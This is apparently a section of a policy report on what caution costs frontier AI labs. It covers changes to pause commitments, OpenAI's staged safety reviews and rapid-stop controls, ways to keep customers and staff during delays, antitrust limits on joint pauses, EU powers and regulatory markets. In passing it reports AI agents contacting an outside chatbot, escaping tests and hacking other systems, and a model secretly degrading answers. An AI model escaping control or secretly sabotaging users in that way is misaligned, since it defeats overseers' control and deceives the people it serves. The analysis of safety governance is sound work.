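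*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces later changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organization that grades labs' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak", and a year later cut it to 1.7. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with non-binding safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

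Anthropic's reason was that if a careful lab stops alone, the labs with the weakest protections will lead the field. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing protections, and argued that an honest limit was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But it warned that other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might drop their promises too. OpenAI has since said that a lab holding back alone can fall behind and that its own pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

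*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* replies that Anthropic gave up the promise as keeping it became more expensive. If a pause cut a lab's value by 2%, it would have cost Anthropic $80 million in 2023 and $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Weakening the policy had no visible financial cost, since investors kept buying in at higher valuations while SaferAI's lower scores were public. But rivals also became stronger over the same period, so the critics and the company may be describing the same pressure.

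On one prediction market, the odds that Anthropic would ever pause fell from about one in three when the policy was new to about 2% by June 2026. Anthropic then paused some training that summer and delayed its next model in November. Dropping the promise evidently didn't stop the company from slowing down, but it did leave it free to choose when and for how long.

A promise that a lab can change by itself gives customers and staff only a rough idea of what the lab will do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold for dangerous abilities, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did pause some work over Astra in August, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework.

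### Rules that make a pause routine

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out more detailed rules. It divides a model's life into three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

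Rules like these require a project's leaders to show that it is safe to continue, rather than leaving a worried researcher to persuade managers to stop a successful project. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation.

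Better controls can also make a pause smaller. In the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, monitoring software detected within 15 minutes that an AI agent was sending questions to an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. It added two more barriers during the eleven-day pause.

OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system fails, the output stops too. Monitoring software also halts a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. This automatic halt may matter more than the 35-second stop, because in September most of the delay came after a person had started checking.

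Suppose Oxbow, the hypothetical lab, spends $30 million a day on computers for training. Leaving them all idle for eleven days costs $330 million. Stopping a single job that uses 5% of them for the same period costs $16.5 million. But if Oxbow can't tell whether its other jobs have the same fault, it still has to stop everything.

Independent reviewers who already know a lab's systems could also shorten a dispute. After the 2023 crisis, customers waited until March 2024 for the law firm WilmerHale's findings. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their working rules cover conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, disputes and publication.

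OpenAI's pauses in 2026 didn't lead to a fight over who ran the company, but its procedures may not be the reason. Managers chose to pause, so nobody had to overrule them. The harder case is a chief executive who wants to continue when the safety reviewers don't. Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her a launch could skip the internal safety board shows how a manager can weaken a procedure without rewriting it.

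### Keeping customers during a delay

The simplest way to keep customers is to leave existing products alone, as OpenAI did during both of its pauses. The lab still has to pay for the extra safety work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass monitoring costs directly on to customers, so its investors will probably bear much of the cost.

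Staged access lets a lab sell a model to vetted customers before it is safe to sell to everyone. By June 2026, Anthropic had given about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. OpenAI offers stronger models to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI charges three times as much for its life sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, as for the previous one. That price suggests some customers will pay a lot for restricted access, though it doesn't show how many.

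This works when the danger comes from who uses a model. It works less well when the model itself misbehaves, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

A lab could also offer a discount until the delayed model arrives. Suppose Oxbow sells $1 billion of AI a month, including $60 million to programmers who will leave during a delay. A 20% discount persuades half of them to stay, so Oxbow keeps $24 million a month that it would have lost. But its other customers will want the discount too. If they claim it on more than $120 million of the $940 million they spend each month, or about 13%, Oxbow loses money on the offer.

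Notice periods are more precise. If the programmers' employers had to give 90 days' notice, a two-month delay would be over before any of them could leave. In return, Oxbow could promise to keep its current models available for a year and to warn customers early about delays. Notice periods do little when customers pay by usage, because they can keep their contracts with Oxbow and send most of their work to a rival.

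Contracts can also make caution more expensive. A startup that needs Oxbow's next model might ask for compensation if it arrives late, which would give Oxbow's managers another reason to release the model before it was safe. Oxbow could instead let the startup cancel without a penalty, which would protect the startup without making Oxbow pay for each extra week of testing.

### Pay that doesn't depend on the next release

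Employees are less likely to fight a delay if it doesn't cost them much. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting for a single large share sale, which the crisis put at risk. A lab could instead hold smaller sales on fixed dates, though it would still need buyers. A stock market listing helps more, because employees can eventually sell their shares without depending on one deal. OpenAI's staff will have to wait until at least 2027 for a listing.

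A lab can also promise employees a fixed dollar value of shares instead of a fixed number. Suppose an engineer at Oxbow is due $200,000 of shares this year, and the price falls from $100 to $90 after a delay. If Oxbow had promised her 2,000 shares, she would lose $20,000. With a fixed dollar value, she gets 2,222 shares and loses nothing, while other shareholders own slightly less of the company.

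This protection against loss would weaken a powerful reason to stay, because employees with fixed-value grants have no chance of a large gain until they receive their shares. A fast-growing lab that used these grants might keep its staff calmer during a pause but lose more of them at other times.

Founders can also reduce what they would personally lose from a delay by pledging to give away their shares. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $24.5 billion at the price on 30 November, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They can do so without losing control because their special share carries the votes. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $490 million from the part they plan to keep, instead of $2.4 billion from the whole stake. But the charitable money also depends on the share price. Anthropic's Public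 Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $86 billion on the same day.

### What quiet procedures can hide

Making conflict less visible can also make it harder for outsiders to learn about danger. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention to the risks of racing than an internal complaint would have. If a lab handles every disagreement in private, customers and investors may stay calm because they don't know there is a problem.

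Anthropic tried a hidden precaution in June. It made its Claude Fable 5 model give worse answers, without telling the user, when someone appeared to be using it to develop a competing advanced model. Researchers found this within hours in the 319-page document that Anthropic published with the model. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". About a day later, Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, but kept it. Customers objected partly because the restriction was secret, so hiding a precaution can damage trust in a lab more than announcing it.

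Pauses are easier to hide than product restrictions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. About two weeks later, it disclosed its own summer pause. Both statements could be true because the pause covered only some training, but outsiders wouldn't have guessed from the August statement that there was a pause.

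In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for employees to report safety problems. Any employee can now propose that OpenAI publish an incident. If people disagree, OpenAI's internal safety advisory group decides, so the company can still keep the most embarrassing incidents private.

A stronger rule would give that decision to the outside assessors and require a report every quarter, even if nothing had gone wrong. The report could list each pause, what caused it, how long it lasted and whether any reviewers wanted a longer one. Customers would get used to reading about small pauses and have less reason to panic about the next one. Some would still leave after learning about a serious danger, and a procedure that hid the danger to keep them would harm them to protect the lab.

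## What could governments and the industry do?

A rule that binds every competing lab can remove most of the cost of caution, because customers can't leave for a rival that hasn't slowed down. No government has yet imposed such a rule on the pace of AI development, and US competition law might make a voluntary agreement illegal. Other measures could reduce losses from disorder, incidents or government retaliation, but the evidence for most of them comes from theory or other industries.

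### What a common rule changes

In the earlier example, the hypothetical lab Oxbow held back a model for two months while its rival Harrow sold a better one, and programmers who always want the best model took $120 million of business elsewhere. If a law made Harrow hold back similar models for the same two months, those programmers would have no better model to switch to, and Oxbow would keep their business. If a fifth of them switched to a foreign developer that the law doesn't reach, Oxbow would lose $24 million.

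Suppose every model had to pass a test before release, and Oxbow's model failed while Harrow's passed. Oxbow would still lose the $120 million, but its customers would go to a model that met the standard, so labs would have a commercial reason to build safer models.

Neither rule stops customers from leaving a lab that leaked their files or seems to be falling apart. Cheating also becomes more tempting, because a lab that secretly keeps training while its rivals wait can build a large lead.

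A joint delay also hurts users, who can't get a better model from another lab as they could if only one lab waited. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Amodei's three steps

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

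The plan that preceded September's sell-off had three steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
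3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted labs to take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, but he wasn't asking them to stop training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

That week, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs but that rivals might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Siddiqui.

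The second step is meant to directly reduce what companies lose by being cautious. The first step makes the second more practical, since Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms find it easier to hold back when they can see what their rivals are doing. But this result is theoretical, and no group of frontier labs has yet tried a joint slowdown.

### China, enforcement and the leaders' advantage

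Chinese labs are the most obvious gap in the plan. Amodei had earlier argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped. In his third step, he asks governments to seek an agreement only "to the extent this is possible".

A short slowdown would matter little, but a two-year slowdown might let a Chinese lab take the lead, unless the lab depends on copying American models or can't get enough chips.

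Enforcement is a problem even among American labs. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a lab can report a broken promise, but the public or the other labs then have to act on it.

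Karpf (2026) also objects, in a longer article called *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on the rate of progress would help preserve its lead. If Harrow is six months behind Oxbow and both start working at half speed, Harrow needs a year to reach where Oxbow is today. A ceiling on how capable models can be would shrink the lead, because Harrow could catch up while Oxbow waited. Whether a slowdown protects the leaders therefore depends on which kind of limit it uses.

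### Why an agreed pause might be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could automatically condemn a joint pause too, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

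Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to test this.

The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how the labs arrange it. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which, if a lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the lab pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models until there is a fix. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause. It is higher if each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and highest if the labs sign a formal agreement with one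 another. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If a court decided that a six-month pause had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each, their losses would be $120 million and the labs would owe $360 million. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

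EU law also bans agreements between competitors that limit production or technical development, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. It exempts agreements that bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition.

Two European Commission decisions suggest which agreements between AI labs EU competition law might allow. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement between washing machine makers to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An agreement to withhold AI models that fail a safety test resembles the washing machine case. But buyers of efficient washing machines saved on their electricity bills, whereas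 many of the people an AI pause would protect wouldn't be the labs' customers. So it may be harder to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

### What a safe harbour would need

A safe harbour is a legal guarantee that certain conduct won't lead to penalties. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests creating one by extending a US law on joint research. That law already requires courts to use the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual losses, but it doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review.

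A narrower exemption could cover only the exchange of safety information, as a 2015 law does for information about cybersecurity threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also replace the guidance on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Alternatively, labs could ask the department to review a particular plan in advance.

Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.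 The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller takes a milder view, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

It is hard to tell how much antitrust law is holding labs back. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this, though neither company would be keen to show a competitor an unreleased model anyway.

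A safe harbour makes caution less damaging to a lab only if the labs then agree to slow down. A law that required them to stop at a defined danger threshold would be stronger, and it would largely remove the antitrust problem, because labs wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it.

### The EU's powers and the Paris Call

Of the existing powers over frontier models that these proposals could build on, the EU's are the strongest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A lab with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The maximum fine for an illegal agreement to slow down would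 be more than three times as high.

These powers address the competitive disadvantage of caution by making it riskier for rivals to neglect safety. They also cover American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, but not those companies' sales elsewhere. It is too early to know whether the powers change how labs behave.

The first cases may involve labs that were relatively open about their failures. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. If regulators investigate mainly the companies that report incidents, other labs will have a reason to keep quiet. The Commission could avoid this by penalizing concealed incidents much more heavily than promptly reported ones.

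The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, has no such powers behind it. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". But The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A lab that delays a model under the call can still lose customers to Google. The alerts could help labs avoid repeating one another's accidents, which would reduce the cost of incidents.

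### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

Governments may struggle to hire enough people who can evaluate the newest models. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to use one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these regulators.

Two companies race for a prize. A reckless company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Being safe costs 1, and the prize is worth 100 per unit of time. A strong regulator catches a reckless company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one. A weak regulator catches nobody. With these numbers, from the paper's main example, Oxbow's average payoffs are:

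| Regulator | Harrow's choice | Oxbow is safe | Oxbow is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Safe | 49 | 60 |
| Weak | Reckless | −1 | 30 |
| Strong | Safe | 49 | 44 |
| Strong | Reckless | 39 | 19 |

For example, if Oxbow alone is reckless under a weak regulator, it earns 40% × 1.5 × 100 = 60. Each company then earns more by being reckless, whatever the other does, so both are reckless and earn 30 instead of the 49 each would earn if both were safe. A strong regulator makes safety more profitable for each company, whatever the other does.

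The companies can see how strong their regulator is before they choose. Being strong costs a regulator 1 more than being weak, and the government has 1.2 to spend on regulators for each company they oversee.

Paying regulators a bounty for each reckless company they catch fails to make companies safer, although it seems efficient. Companies behave safely under a strong regulator, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and ends up with a loss. A weak regulator loses nothing, so regulators stay weak and companies stay reckless.

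Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed a reckless company. A strong regulator then earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A weak one has to give back its payment and earns nothing. In general, the payment must satisfy:

payment > extra cost of being strong ÷ (1 − weak regulator's catch rate²)

The model squares the catch rate because a regulator must catch both reckless companies to keep its payment. If weak regulators caught half of all reckless companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, so 1.2 would no longer be enough.

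Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is doing best. Vigilance payments produced many more strong regulators and safe companies than bounties did. But once companies were reliably safe, some regulators grew complacent and recklessness returned.

A government regulator with the same catch rate eliminated recklessness wherever the companies would jointly have been better off being safe, but it also slowed them down when speed was worth the risk. Private regulators slowed companies less in those cases because they stopped investing when they couldn't deter anyone.

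The comparison depends heavily on how the model counts harm. In the basic version, a disaster harms only the company that causes it. If recklessness quadrupled a company's speed, recklessness would therefore count as the better choice unless the risk of disaster was above about 75%, an absurd standard for a disaster that kills bystanders. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, over-regulation matters much less and the case for strong regulators improves.

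A regulatory market would slow reckless companies, so their more cautious rivals would lose less by being careful. It would also reduce losses from incidents by making accidents less frequent. But the evidence for this comes from a simulation, and the government would need enough expertise of its own to discover what the private regulators missed.

Anthropic has proposed something similar to Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger. Labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule avoids rewarding a favourable report, but in Bova and colleagues' model a flat fee gives evaluators no reason to be good at their job. Congress could improve the bill by making evaluators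 return their fee if they miss a danger they should have found.

### Disclosure, insurance, audits and procurement

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that buyers, insurers and investors would reward safer AI if they had better information. They use a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × uncertainty)

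Suppose a bank expects a $10 million return from using Oxbow's model, with a standard deviation of $6 million. The bank's aversion to risk is 0.5, meaning it subtracts half the standard deviation from the expected return, so the project is worth $7 million to it. If a standard safety report reduces the standard deviation to $4 million, the project is worth $8 million, and the bank would pay Oxbow up to $1 million more.

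Standard disclosure can help a careful lab earn back some of the cost of caution. Requiring every lab to report its pauses regularly would also reduce the cost of disorder. But the formula counts only the bank's own returns, not harm to strangers. In Tsoy's model, an AI provider may underinvest even in safety that benefits its customers.

Insurers can reward precautions with lower premiums. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs and made other improvements when premiums rose. Insurers could similarly charge a business less if it uses a model with good security, which would help reduce the cost of incidents.

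Insurance works best for small, independent accidents. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It can expect about ten claims, or $10 million. If all the businesses use the same model and any failure hits them all at once, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could cover some of that loss. They couldn't cover an accident too large for the whole insurance industry, and Anthropic's prospectus says such an accident is possible.

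Audits give insurers and customers evidence beyond a lab's own claims, and large buyers can require an audit in their contracts. If a government bought only models that had passed the same outside audit, Oxbow wouldn't lose government sales to a competitor that had skipped it. But the government's buying power can also make caution more expensive, as it did when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of Claude.

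Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Their evidence comes mostly from other industries, and airlines' public accident records haven't helped passengers identify safer airlines. Disclosure will probably help business customers more, because they can test a model themselves.

### Protecting suppliers and whistleblowers

None of these measures would have stopped the government from blacklisting Anthropic. Congress could require officials to give a supplier their evidence and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk, except in a real emergency. It could also limit any ban to the systems at risk and rewrite the 2018 law so that openly insisting on contract terms doesn't count as manipulation. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it could no longer turn a disagreement over terms into a wider boycott.

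This is the only measure here aimed at government retaliation, and the evidence for it comes from one dispute. Existing law already gave Anthropic considerable protection, but not from the exclusion under the 2018 law. A smaller lab also might not survive months of litigation.

Whistleblower protection mainly helps regulators discover cheating, which makes any industry-wide rule more credible. California's SB 53 already bars large AI developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it covers only employees who work on serious safety risks. A federal law could cover all staff and contractors and protect shares they have already earned. That would have helped people who left OpenAI while it still required them to promise silence to keep their shares.

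A confidential route to a regulator could also reduce labs' losses from visible conflict, because a worried researcher wouldn't have to resign in public to get attention. Some reports would still become public and embarrass a lab. If research on directors who resign in protest is a guide, much of the resulting loss would reflect problems that already existed.

### The case against intervention

The Trump administration has resisted creating an AI equivalent of the US drug regulator because it fears stifling innovation in the race with China, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both views can be right, because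 slow approval matters little when products last for decades but a lot when a model is out of date within months.

Regulation can also protect large companies from small ones. If approval costs $50 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a lab with $50 billion in revenue, but half for a startup with $100 million. A rule that covers only the most capable models would avoid much of this problem, though it would also exempt a small lab that is careless with a slightly weaker model.

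The evidence of a market penalty is weak, which is another argument against intervening. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without an antitrust exemption or a law that bound their rivals, and neither clearly lost business as a result. If caution does companies little commercial harm, governments don't need to offset that harm. But those pauses were short, and the labs chose when to take them. Even if a long pause also did little commercial harm, labs would still have little reason to pay for precautions that protect people who aren't their customers.

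Governments can also abuse the power to block a model. A federal judge found that the administration that would enforce a new US law had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic's draft bill would limit this power to foreseeable, imminent risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to be of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This limit would make abuse harder, but it could also stop the government from acting on a serious danger that is not yet imminent.
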